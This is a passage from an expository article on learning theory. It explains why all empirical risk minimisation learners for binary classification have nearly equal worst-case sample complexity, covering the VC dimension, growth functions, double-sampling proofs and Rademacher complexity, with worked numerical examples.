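# How many examples empirical risk minimisation needs in binary classification, and why all ERM learners are nearly equally good

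## Empirical risk minimisation, sample complexity and the VC dimension

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a basic method of supervised machine learning. Given labelled examples and a fixed set of candidate rules, it selects a rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. In binary classification, each example has one of two labels, such as spam or not spam. The theory of ERM goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970 and to Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Its main question is how many examples ERM needs before the selected rule also does well on new cases. Several rules often tie for the fewest mistakes, and ERM does not specify which to choose. In binary classification, this choice can change the worst-case number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

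### Errors, hypotheses and samples

An instance is an object to be classified, such as an email, a photograph or a point on a line. A hypothesis h is a function that gives every instance the label 0 or 1, and a hypothesis class H is a set of such functions. An unknown probability distribution D generates pairs (x, y), where x is an instance and y is its label. The learner receives a sample S of m pairs, drawn independently from D, and outputs a function from instances to labels.

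The true error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a new pair (x, y) drawn from D. The sample error of h is the fraction of the m pairs in S for which h(x) ≠ y. The goal is a low true error, but a learner can compute only the sample error. An ERM learner for H is any rule that, for every sample, returns a hypothesis with the lowest sample error in H.

L* is the lowest true error of any hypothesis in H. In the realizable case, some hypothesis in H has true error zero, so L* = 0. With probability 1, that hypothesis makes no mistakes on the sample, so the output of an ERM learner makes none either, and the learner is then called consistent. In the agnostic case, nothing constrains the labels. The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of two papayas that have the same colour and softness but may still taste different, in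 which case no rule based on colour and softness is perfect. A learner should therefore be judged by how much the true error of its output exceeds L*.

The accuracy parameter ε is the excess error we accept. It must be positive because a finite sample misses some of the fine detail of D. The confidence parameter δ is the probability of failure we accept, since the sample may be unrepresentative. On an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty, a small sample may contain only bad ones, and an ERM learner may then label every papaya "not tasty" and be wrong 70% of the time. A learner meets the (ε, δ) guarantee with m examples if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, its output has true error at most L* + ε.

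### ERM is a family of learners

An ERM learner is any learner that outputs a hypothesis with the lowest sample error. Several hypotheses can share that error, and each rule for choosing among them gives a different ERM learner.

Thresholds on a line are a simple example of this. For a real number a, let h_a label x with 1 if x < a and with 0 otherwise. Suppose the sample has the points 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40 with label 1, and the points 0.70 and 0.90 with label 0. Every threshold above 0.40 and up to 0.70 fits the sample without mistakes. One ERM learner always returns the largest such threshold, here 0.70. Another returns the midpoint of the gap, 0.55. If the instances are uniform on [0, 1] and the true threshold is 0.50, the first learner's output has a true error of 0.20 and the second's has 0.05. If the true threshold is 0.68, the errors are 0.02 and 0.13, so the first learner does better.

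A larger sample shrinks the gap between the last 1 and the first 0, so a tie-breaking rule can do less harm. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that every ERM learner for thresholds meets the guarantee in the realizable case once m is at least ln(2/δ)/ε. The proof considers a stretch of probability ε on each side of the true threshold. If the sample has a point in both stretches, every consistent threshold lies within them and has error at most ε. The sample misses a given stretch with probability (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm), so it misses at least one of the two with probability at most 2e^(−εm), which is at most δ for this m. For ε = δ = 0.05, 74 examples are enough.

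Noise can widen the ties. If the label of 0.25 in the small sample is changed from 1 to 0, every threshold makes at least one mistake. Thresholds in two separate ranges make exactly one, those above 0.10 and up to 0.25 and those above 0.40 and up to 0.70. An ERM learner may return a threshold from either range.

Practical algorithms break ties too, usually as a by-product of how they work. For half-planes, which label the points on one side of a line 1 and the rest 0, *Understanding Machine Learning* describes two algorithms that are ERM learners in the realizable case. Linear programming turns each example into a linear inequality on the weights that define the line, then uses a solver to find weights that satisfy all the inequalities. Any such weights will do for ERM, so the solver is given a dummy objective. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, starts from weights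 of zero. It repeatedly finds an example that the current line misclassifies and adds it to the weights, with a sign that depends on the label, until no misclassified example is left. The two algorithms will generally produce different lines.

A more abstract method is to put all hypotheses in a fixed order and return the first one that fits the sample. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) used it in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* to show that a consistent learner always exists. *The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) uses it to break ties among hypotheses with equal sample error, and calls the resulting learner a globally consistent ERM.

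### Sample complexity, for one learner and for many

The sample complexity of a learner A, written m_A(ε, δ), is the smallest number such that, with that many examples or more, A meets the (ε, δ) guarantee on every allowed distribution. The agnostic case allows every distribution, while the realizable case allows only those on which some hypothesis in H has zero error. If no number suffices, the sample complexity is infinite. Each learner's sample complexity depends on its own worst distribution, which may be easy for another ERM learner.

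Two quantities then bracket the whole ERM family. In the notation of Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2014), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*,

m_PAC(ε, δ) = the infimum of m_A(ε, δ) over all learners A,

m_ERM(ε, δ) = the supremum of m_A(ε, δ) over all ERM learners A for H.

Any ERM learner A is one of the learners in the infimum and one of the ERM learners in the supremum, so

m_PAC ≤ m_A ≤ m_ERM.

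If m_PAC and m_ERM are close, no ERM learner can be much worse than another, and none can be much worse than the best learner of any kind.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, call a learner proper if it always outputs a member of H and improper if it may output other functions. ERM learners are proper by definition, but the infimum in m_PAC also includes improper learners, such as those that take a majority vote among several hypotheses, which makes it a demanding benchmark. Neither quantity accounts for computing time. Finding the half-space with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in the agnostic case, but a rule that returns it is still an ERM learner.

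### Shattering and the VC dimension

These numbers depend on how flexible H is, meaning which labellings it can produce on finite sets of instances. The number of hypotheses is a poor measure of flexibility, since there are infinitely many thresholds, yet 74 examples can be enough.

H shatters a finite set of instances if, for every way of labelling the set with 0s and 1s, some hypothesis in H produces that labelling. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, of H is the size d of the largest set that H shatters. If H shatters sets of every size, d is infinite. To show that the dimension equals d, one must find one set of size d that H shatters and show that H shatters no set of size d + 1.

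Thresholds have VC dimension 1. Any threshold above a point c labels it as 1, and any threshold below c labels it as 0. For two points c₁ < c₂, no threshold labels c₁ as 0 and c₂ as 1.

Intervals, which assign 1 to points inside them and 0 to points outside, have VC dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither. Given three, no interval covers the outer two without the middle one.

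The VC dimension of half-planes is 3. Half-planes shatter the corners of any triangle. A line can separate any one corner from the other two, and either side can be labelled 1, which gives six labellings. A line that misses the triangle gives the remaining two, all 0 and all 1. Half-planes cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies in the triangle or on the segment spanned by others, no half-plane can label it 0 and the others 1, because a half-plane that contains the others also contains it. Otherwise the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and no half-plane can label one pair of opposite corners 1 and the other pair 0, because the diagonals cross and their crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. In n-dimensional space, half-spaces have VC dimension n + 1.

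The VC dimension d equals the number of free parameters in these examples, but not in general. The class of sine curves x ↦ sin(θx), rounded to 0 or 1, has one parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension. For a finite class, d is at most log₂ of the number of hypotheses, because shattering d points requires 2^d different hypotheses. However, d can be far below this bound. For example, the class of thresholds on the points 1 to k grows with k, while d stays at 1.

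When H shatters a set, any labels on part of the set leave every labelling of the remaining points possible. No learner in this model can therefore learn a class of infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, sets out the standard result that H is learnable exactly when d is finite, and that ERM then learns it. ERM succeeds in this case because finite d ensures uniform convergence, which means that for large enough samples the sample error and the true error are close for all hypotheses in H at once.

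### The growth function

The VC dimension records where H stops producing every labelling. The growth function records how many labellings it still produces after that. It is the largest number of distinct labellings that H gives on any m instances. Up to m = d it equals 2^m. Beyond d it grows only polynomially, by a lemma that Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published independently in 1972. For d ≥ 1 and m ≥ d,

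growth function at m ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m.

*Understanding Machine Learning* proves the bound from a stronger claim, that the number of labellings H produces on any finite set C is at most the number of subsets of C that H shatters, counting the empty set. No shattered subset has more than d elements, so the sum of binomial coefficients follows. The proof of the claim is by induction on the size of C. Let c be one point of C and C′ the rest. The number of labellings of C equals the number of labellings of C′, plus the number of those labellings that H can extend to c with both a 0 and a 1. By induction, the first number is at most the number of shattered subsets that do not contain c. To bound the second, consider only the hypotheses that have a partner in H agreeing with them on C′ and differing at c.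 If this smaller class shatters a subset B of C′, then H shatters B ∪ {c}, so by induction the second number is at most the number of shattered subsets that contain c. Adding the two bounds proves the claim. The bound (em/d)^d then follows from multiplying each term C(m, i) of the binomial sum by (m/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1. The new sum is at most (m/d)^d · (1 + d/m)^m, and (1 + d/m)^m ≤ e^d.

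For 100 points the counts look like this:

| Class | d | Labellings of 100 points, at most | (em/d)^d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 101 | about 272 |
| Intervals | 2 | 5,051 | about 18,500 |
| Half-planes | 3 | 9,902 | about 744,000 |

All of these are far smaller than the number of conceivable labellings, 2^100, which has 31 digits. The bound is loose for half-planes, because d = 3 but their growth function, m² − m + 2, is a polynomial of degree only 2. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, use this kind of slack to get sharper results than d alone would give, by bounding the sample complexity of ERM directly from the growth function.

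### The theorem

With these definitions in place, Daniely and colleagues state the central result as two chains of inequalities. There are absolute constants C₁ and C₂, the same for every class, such that in the realizable case

C₁ · (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε ≤ m_PAC ≤ m_ERM ≤ C₂ · (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

and in the agnostic case

C₁ · (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² ≤ m_PAC ≤ m_ERM ≤ C₂ · (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

They credit the theorem to Vapnik (1995) and to Bartlett and Mendelson (2002). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) instead credits Michel Talagrand's 1994 work with removing an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the VC term in the early agnostic bounds for ERM.

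Dividing the right end of each chain by the left end bounds how many times more examples one ERM learner can need than another for the same class. This ratio is the constant C₂/C₁ in the agnostic case. In the realizable case, for ε below 1/e, it is at most that constant times ln(1/ε). The logarithm grows slowly, from 4.6 at ε = 0.01 to 13.8 at ε = 0.000001. It also multiplies only d, so it matters little when δ is so small that ln(1/δ) is much larger than d ln(1/ε). Filmus and colleagues note, though, that for some classes the worst ERM learner does need the extra logarithmic factor. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that the best learner never needs it, since m_PAC in the realizable case matches the lower bound up to a constant for every class.

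The theorem's lower bounds require a sufficiently rich class, because a class with a single hypothesis needs no examples and a class of two exact complements needs only one. Hanneke assumes at least three hypotheses. The lower bounds also require ε and δ to be small, and Hanneke quotes the realizable one for ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100. On uncountable instance spaces, the theorem also requires a measure-theoretic condition. Ben-David (2015), in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, gives examples of classes of dimension 1 that violate this condition and on which an ERM learner fails badly. Daniely and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a countable instance space.

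"Nearly equally good" compares the numbers of examples that learners need on their worst distributions. On a particular distribution, one ERM learner may do far better than another, just as the thresholds 0.70 and 0.55 had quite different errors on the same data. The comparison also holds only up to constants, and the known constants are large. Blumer and colleagues proved that in the realizable case every consistent learner succeeds with max((4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)) examples, which comes to 1,686 for half-planes with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. For the same problem, the lower bounds that Hanneke quotes, (d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), show only that every learner needs at least 42. The two figures differ by a factor of 40, and ln(1/ε) accounts for a factor of only 2.3.

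## The upper bound for every ERM learner when a perfect hypothesis exists

The theorem's upper bound for the realizable case is of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. Its short proof shows why tie-breaking makes no difference to the bound and where the logarithm comes from. The running example is a class of VC dimension d = 10 with ε = δ = 0.01, such as half-spaces in nine dimensions or axis-parallel boxes in five. For either class, 29,464 examples are enough.

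### One event for all learners

A hypothesis is bad if its true error exceeds ε. In the realizable case, an ERM learner outputs a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the sample, so it can output a bad one only if some bad hypothesis in H fits the whole sample. Let B be the event that such a hypothesis exists. Then every ERM learner outputs a bad hypothesis with probability at most P(B).

B depends on H, D and the sample, but not on the learner, so a bound on P(B) also bounds the failure probability of every ERM learner, however it breaks ties. For any given D, some ERM learner returns a bad hypothesis whenever one fits the sample, so its failure probability is exactly P(B). Therefore m_ERM is the number of examples needed to bring P(B) down to δ on every realizable distribution.

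Blumer and colleagues describe event B geometrically. A hypothesis's error region is the set of instances it labels wrongly. B occurs when some error region has probability greater than ε but contains no sample points.

### A finite class

If H is finite, a bound on P(B) takes two lines. A bad hypothesis labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Hence P(B) ≤ |H|e^(−εm), which is at most δ once

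m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The smallest class with d = 10 consists of all 1,024 labellings of ten points. For this class, 1,154 examples are enough when ε = δ = 0.01.

Because |H| appears only inside a logarithm, the bound stays moderate even for enormous classes. Ten numbers define a half-space in nine dimensions. If a computer stores each of them in 32 bits, there are at most 2^320 half-spaces, and 22,642 examples are enough, provided that one of these half-spaces is perfect. With 64 bits per number, the bound rises to 44,822, and with real numbers it is infinite. Yet the extra digits hardly change how half-spaces can label a given set of points, so a better bound should count labellings instead of hypotheses.

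### A second sample

Counting the labellings of the sample alone does not work, because all hypotheses that fit the sample label it in the same way, whether their true error is 0 or 0.9. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, avoided this problem by imagining a second sample. Blumer and colleagues adapted this argument to the realizable case, and the proof below follows their version.

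Let S be the learner's sample, and draw m further examples S′ from D. The learner never sees S′, which exists only for the sake of the proof. Let B′ be the event that some hypothesis in H fits all of S but makes at least εm/2 mistakes on S′. The claim is that, for m ≥ 2/ε,

P(B) ≤ 2 · P(B′).

Suppose that B occurs, and pick a bad hypothesis h that fits S. The choice of h depends only on S, and S′ is independent of S. The mistakes of h on S′ therefore behave like m independent coin flips, each of which comes up "mistake" with some probability p > ε. Their expected number is pm, which is more than εm, so h should usually make at least half that many. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, confirms this. The variance is at most pm, so the chance of fewer than pm/2 mistakes is at most pm/(pm/2)² = 4/(pm). This is below 1/2 when m ≥ 8/ε. For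 m between 2/ε and 8/ε, Blumer and colleagues check the binomial probabilities case by case. Whenever B occurs, then, B′ follows with probability at least 1/2, which proves the claim. (On uncountable instance spaces, this step needs the measure-theoretic condition mentioned earlier.)

The factor of 2 accounts for only about 220 of the 29,464 examples in the running example. Accepting it lets the proof work with B′, which involves only the mistakes that hypotheses make on 2m points, instead of true errors, which depend on all of D.

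### Dividing the points at random

The 2m examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so drawing S and then S′ is equivalent to drawing all 2m examples first and then picking m of them at random to serve as S. In the second procedure, we can hold the 2m examples fixed and treat only the division as random.

Consider a single hypothesis that makes k mistakes on the 2m examples. It can cause B′ only if k is at least εm/2 and all k mistakes land in S′. The probability of that is

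m/(2m) · (m − 1)/(2m − 1) · … · (m − k + 1)/(2m − k + 1) ≤ 2^(−k) ≤ 2^(−εm/2).

The first factor is the chance that the first mistake lands in S′. The second is the chance that the second mistake does too, given that the first occupies one of the m places there, and so on. No factor exceeds 1/2.

The calculation no longer depends on D, so the final bound holds for every realizable distribution. In the running example with m = 29,464, a hypothesis can cause B′ only if it makes at least 148 mistakes on the 58,928 examples. The chance that a random division puts none of the misclassified examples in S is less than 10^(−44).

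### Counting the labellings

Whether a hypothesis causes B′ depends only on how it labels the 2m fixed instances. Two hypotheses with the same labelling make the same mistakes, so the union bound needs only one term for each labelling. The number of terms is at most the growth function at 2m, which is at most (2em/d)^d by the lemma of Sauer and Shelah. Together with the factor of 2, this gives

P(B) ≤ 2 · (2em/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2).

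The first power is a polynomial in m of degree d, and the second shrinks exponentially in m, so their product goes to zero as m grows, however large d is. In the running example, H can produce at most about 10^42 labellings of the 58,928 instances. Each labelling causes B′ with probability at most 4.5 × 10^(−45). These probabilities sum to at most about 0.005, and doubling that gives δ = 0.01.

The count includes labellings that a particular learner would never output. In problems with more than two labels, Daniely and colleagues get better bounds for some ERM learners by counting only the labellings each learner can output.

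Only the first step uses the assumption that H contains a perfect hypothesis, so Blumer and colleagues prove the inequality for any target function, whether or not it is in H. With high probability, every hypothesis in H that fits the sample has error at most ε. If H contains a perfect hypothesis, an ERM learner's output always fits the sample, so the bound applies to it.

### Solving for m, and the source of the logarithm

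The bound on P(B) is at most δ when

εm/2 ≥ d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ).

Solving for m introduces the logarithm because m appears on both sides. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the smallest m that satisfies the inequality (above the trivial range of very small m) is 29,464. The left side is then 147.3, and on the right the labellings contribute 139.7 and the confidence term 7.6.

To see the general form, write m = 2dt/ε and divide the inequality by d. It becomes

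t ≥ log₂(1/ε) + log₂(4e) + log₂ t + log₂(2/δ)/d.

The term log₂(1/ε) comes from the count of labellings. Ruling out errors as small as ε takes at least on the order of d/ε points, and the bound on the number of labellings of that many points grows like (1/ε)^d. The exponent εm/2 has to outweigh the logarithm of this bound, which grows like d ln(1/ε). If the number of relevant labellings were only exponential in d, regardless of ε, the same proof would give a bound without the logarithm.

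The remaining unknown, log₂ t, is harmless. It never exceeds t/2 + 0.09, so the inequality holds whenever t/2 is at least the sum of the other terms plus 0.09. In terms of m, it is enough that

m ≥ (4/ε) · (d log₂(12/ε) + log₂(2/δ)).

For ε ≤ 1/12, log₂(12/ε) is at most 2 log₂(1/ε), so this bound has the theorem's form, C₂ · (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. In the running example it gives 43,973 examples, about 50% more than the exact solution.

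The table below shows how the exact solution grows as ε shrinks, with d = 10 and δ = 0.01. The last column uses Blumer and colleagues' formula from the previous section, which for these values is (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε).

| ε | m from the inequality | εm/d | m from the formula of Blumer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 5,618 |
| 0.01 | 29,464 | 29.5 | 82,755 |
| 0.001 | about 367,000 | 36.7 | about 1,093,000 |
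| 0.0001 | about 4,390,000 | 43.9 | about 13,590,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in ε adds a little over 7 to εm/d, which would settle at a constant without the logarithm. Of this increase, 2 log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 comes directly from log₂(1/ε), and the rest comes from log₂ t.

Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra examples than increasing accuracy. In the running example, lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the requirement by 10%, from 29,464 to 32,395, because ln(1/δ) is added to the d-term instead of multiplying it.

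The union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all labellings as if no two could fail on the same division. Labellings that make nearly the same mistakes tend to fail together, so the sum can be far larger than the probability that at least one fails. For some classes, but not all, this overcounting is the only reason the logarithm appears in the bound.

### The bound as an error rate

In practice the sample size is often given, and the question is how large the error can be. Solving the same inequality for ε gives the answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits the sample has true error at most

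(2/m) · (d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) uses the bound in this form. Up to constants, it is (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m. Here m/d is the number of examples per dimension, and ln(m/d) plays the same role as ln(1/ε) did before.

For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.197 at 1,000 examples, 0.026 at 10,000 and 0.0033 at 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data reduces the bound by a factor of only 60, because its logarithmic term grows with the number of examples. With 140 examples (14 per dimension) or fewer, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

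### How loose the constants are

The formula of Blumer and colleagues requires 82,755 examples in the running example, 2.8 times as many as the inequality from which they derive it, because they make two simplifications. First, they split εm/2 into equal halves and require one half to cover the labellings and the other to cover the confidence term. Covering the labellings takes almost all of εm/2 here, so the split alone raises m to about 60,000. Second, they replace the logarithm that contains m with 2 log₂(13/ε), which raises m to 82,755. When d, ε and δ are known, it is better to solve the inequality numerically.

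The inequality is itself loose. A bad hypothesis fits m examples with probability at most e^(−εm), but the two-sample argument uses only 2^(−εm/2), or about e^(−0.35εm), which weakens the exponent by almost a factor of three. Thresholds on a line show how loose the whole argument is. For ε = δ = 0.05, the direct proof in the previous section needed 74 examples. Thresholds produce at most 2m + 1 labellings of 2m points, and with this exact count the general argument needs 625 examples. Both figures hold for every consistent learner, so the difference is due entirely to the method of proof.

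For boxes, Blumer and colleagues directly analyse the ERM learner that returns the smallest box containing all the sample points with label 1. Their argument resembles the one for thresholds, with a thin slab of probability ε/(2n) along each of the 2n faces of the true box in n dimensions. If the sample has a point in every slab, the error is at most ε, and (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ) examples are enough for this to happen with probability at least 1 − δ. In five dimensions, with ε = δ = 0.01, that is 6,908 examples, compared with 29,464 from the general bound. The smaller number applies only to this learner, since another consistent learner might return a box that is too large.

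The step from the growth function to (2em/d)^d is another source of slack. Filmus and colleagues show what happens if one skips it. If the growth function is at most C·m^k for every m, then a number of examples of order

(k ln(k/ε) + ln C + ln(1/δ)) / ε

is enough for every ERM learner. The exponent k now multiplies the logarithm in place of d. For half-planes, k is 2 while d is 3. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, solving the inequality with d = 3 reduces the earlier figure of 1,686 examples to 781, and using the exact growth function reduces it further to 558. About two-thirds of the original figure was therefore due to simplifications in the calculation.

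For a finite class, the bound can use either the number of hypotheses or the VC dimension, and neither choice is always better. With d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, counting hypotheses gives the better bound until H has about 10^126 members. Some finite classes are much larger. Blumer and colleagues consider linear rules on n yes-or-no features. There are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) such rules, but d is at most n + 1, so the finite-class bound grows like n² and the VC bound like n. For n = 1,000 and the same ε and δ, counting hypotheses gives a bound of at least 34.6 million examples, while the VC dimension gives 2.8 million.

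### Where the proof came from

The bound for finite classes came first. Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman (2015) tell its history in *Measures of Complexity*. In the early 1960s, Vapnik and Chervonenkis were working in Moscow on Generalized Portrait, an algorithm that separates two groups of points with a hyperplane. They wanted to know why a rule that makes no errors on the training data should make few on new data. In a 1964 publication with L. Dronfort, they showed that if there are N possible rules, such a rule's error on new data is with high probability at most about log N divided by the number of examples. Other researchers objected that the result covered only finitely many rules and allowed no training errors.

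Vapnik and Chervonenkis answered the first objection with the growth function. They had a draft of the new results in July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. *In hindsight*, Bottou's commentary on the three-page announcement, notes that the announcement already contained the polynomial bound on the number of labellings, though without a proof. The 1971 paper bounded the growth function by a polynomial of degree d + 1, and Sauer reduced the degree to d in 1972.

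The 1971 paper also answered the second objection, because its main theorem allows training errors. For m ≥ 2/ε², the probability that the sample error and the true error of some hypothesis differ by more than ε is at most

4 · (growth function at 2m) · e^(−ε²m/8).

The proof uses the same steps as the one above: a second sample, a random rearrangement of the 2m points and a count of labellings. A hypothesis that fits the sample has sample error zero, so the theorem also covers the realizable case. But its exponent contains ε² instead of ε, so in the running example it requires 13.1 million examples instead of 29,464. It requires more because its proof has to rule out a gap between two error frequencies, which chance can easily produce. In the realizable case, the proof only has to rule out hypotheses whose mistakes all fall in one half, which is much less likely to happen by chance. Hanneke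 traces the faster rate for consistent learners to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book, *Theory of Pattern Recognition*.

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) treated learning as a computational problem and asked which classes a machine can learn in a polynomial number of steps. Blumer and colleagues (1989) brought the two lines of work together by extending Valiant's model to regions of Euclidean space and using the VC dimension to bound the number of examples. They also simplified the argument for the realizable case, following David Haussler and Emo Welzl's work on the related geometric problem of choosing a small set of points that hits every sufficiently large region.

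For half-spaces, their theorem gives the perceptron and linear programming the same guarantee. An earlier bound for half-spaces had grown roughly as 1/ε².

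## The upper bound for every ERM learner when no perfect hypothesis need exist

In the agnostic case, even the best hypothesis in H may err on the sample, so the proof has to compare sample error with true error for every hypothesis in H. A union bound over labellings leaves a factor of ln(1/ε) in the bound. Obtaining the theorem's bound, of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², requires a finer argument with larger constants.

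### Why uniform convergence is enough

Write L(h) for the true error of a hypothesis and L_S(h) for its sample error. Suppose the two differ by at most ε/2 for every hypothesis in H. Let ĥ be the output of any ERM learner, and let h be any hypothesis in H. Then

L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h) + ε/2 ≤ L(h) + ε.

The first and last steps hold by assumption, and the middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest sample error in H. Since h can be any hypothesis in H, L(ĥ) is at most L* + ε.

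Uniform convergence therefore guarantees that ERM works, however it breaks ties. By the same argument, if a learner's output has a sample error within η of the lowest, its true error is at most L* + ε + η. This is useful for classes such as half-spaces, where finding the exact minimum is NP-hard.

The same reasoning works for other measures of error. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, judge a hypothesis by its worst error over all distributions close to D. This robust error never falls when the ordinary error rises, so an ERM learner also minimises it on the sample. The learner's excess robust error is at most twice the largest gap between a hypothesis's robust error on the sample and its true robust error.

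Uniform convergence is sufficient for success, but not necessary. Suppose one hypothesis has true error 0.5 and sample error 0.4, while another has both errors near 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first hypothesis violates the assumption, yet no ERM learner will return it. The probability of a large gap somewhere in H is therefore only an upper bound on the failure probability of the worst ERM learner, whereas in the realizable case the probability of the event B equalled it exactly.

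For a single hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality controls the gap. The sample error is an average of m independent zeros and ones, and it exceeds its mean by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²). The same bound holds for falling short by more than t. If H is finite, a union bound over all hypotheses and both directions, with t = ε/2, shows that

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2|H|/δ)

examples are enough for every ERM learner. For the class of all 1,024 labellings of ten points, with ε = δ = 0.01, this is 244,596 examples, compared with 1,154 in the realizable case.

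The number of examples is larger because of the size of chance fluctuations. After m flips of a fair coin, the frequency of heads typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√m), so estimating an error rate near 1/2 to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples.

### The union bound over labellings

For infinite classes, the 1971 inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis bounds the largest gap by double sampling and a count of labellings. For gaps of ε/2, its exponent ε²m/8 becomes ε²m/32. The resulting condition is

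m ≥ (32/ε²) · (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)).

When m is near d/ε², the logarithm on the right is about 2 ln(1/ε) plus a constant, so the bound is of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

In the running example, with d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the smallest m that satisfies the condition is about 57.1 million. At that m, the bracket is 178.5, with 172.5 from the labellings and 6.0 from the confidence term. Removing the logarithm requires replacing the count of labellings with something smaller.

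### Rademacher complexity

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, measure the flexibility of a class by how well it can fit pure noise. For this purpose, recode the labels 0 and 1 as −1 and +1. Let x₁, …, x_m be the sample instances, and let σ₁, …, σ_m be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The Rademacher complexity of H is

R_m = E[ max over h in H of (1/m) · Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ],

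where the expectation is over both the instances and the signs. (Bartlett and Mendelson's own definition takes the absolute value of the sum and multiplies it by 2.)

The sum is the number of points where h agrees with the random signs minus the number where it disagrees. If an ERM learner trained on coin-flip labels has expected sample error e, then R_m = 1 − 2e. R_m is 0 for a class with one hypothesis, where e = 1/2, and 1 for a class that shatters every sample, where e = 0. For thresholds on 100 distinct points, e is about 0.425, so R₁₀₀ is about 0.15.

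This interpretation also gives a way to estimate R_m. Bartlett and Mendelson show that an estimate from one sample and one draw of the signs differs from R_m by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−mt²/2). But computing the estimate requires solving an ERM problem on random labels, which is computationally hard for many interesting classes.

#### From the largest gap to random signs

Let U be the largest value of L(h) − L_S(h) over H. Symmetrisation bounds the expected value of U by R_m in three steps.

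The first step introduces a second sample S′, as in the previous section. L(h) is the average of L_S′(h) over all possible S′. The maximum of averages never exceeds the average of maxima, so the expected value of U is at most the expected maximum of L_S′(h) − L_S(h).

The second step introduces the signs σᵢ. Swapping the i-th examples of S and S′ leaves their joint distribution unchanged and reverses the sign of the i-th term in the difference. Multiplying each term by its σᵢ therefore leaves the expected maximum unchanged.

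The third step separates the two samples. With labels coded as ±1, the indicator of a mistake on (x, y) equals (1 − y·h(x))/2. The constant 1/2 cancels in the difference, which leaves half a signed sum over S and half a signed sum over S′. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so the two halves can be bounded separately. Whatever the label, σᵢyᵢ is a fair random sign, so each half contributes R_m/2. Hence E[U] ≤ R_m. Since R_m does not depend on the labels, the bound is the same for clean and noisy data.

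#### From the average to high probability

It remains to show that U seldom exceeds its mean by much. Replacing one example changes every sample error by at most 1/m, so it changes U by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality then gives

P(U > E[U] + t) ≤ e^(−2mt²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H therefore satisfies

L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + R_m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

For ERM, this one-sided bound is nearly all that the earlier chain of inequalities needs. Its first step concerns the output ĥ, which depends on the sample, so the bound has to hold for all of H. Its last step concerns one fixed hypothesis, the best in H, and Hoeffding's inequality covers it. Allowing each step to fail with probability δ/2 gives, for every ERM learner and with probability at least 1 − δ,

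L(ĥ) ≤ L* + R_m + √(2 ln(2/δ)/m).

If no hypothesis attains L*, the same bound follows by taking hypotheses whose errors approach L*. The confidence term has the form the theorem requires, with ln(1/δ) separate from d. The rest of the proof must bound R_m by a constant times √(d/m).

### The finite-class lemma leaves the logarithm

The simplest bound on R_m uses a lemma about finite sets of vectors. If a set contains N vectors a in m-dimensional space, each of length at most r, then

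E[ max over a of (1/m) · Σ σᵢaᵢ ] ≤ (r/m) · √(2 ln N).

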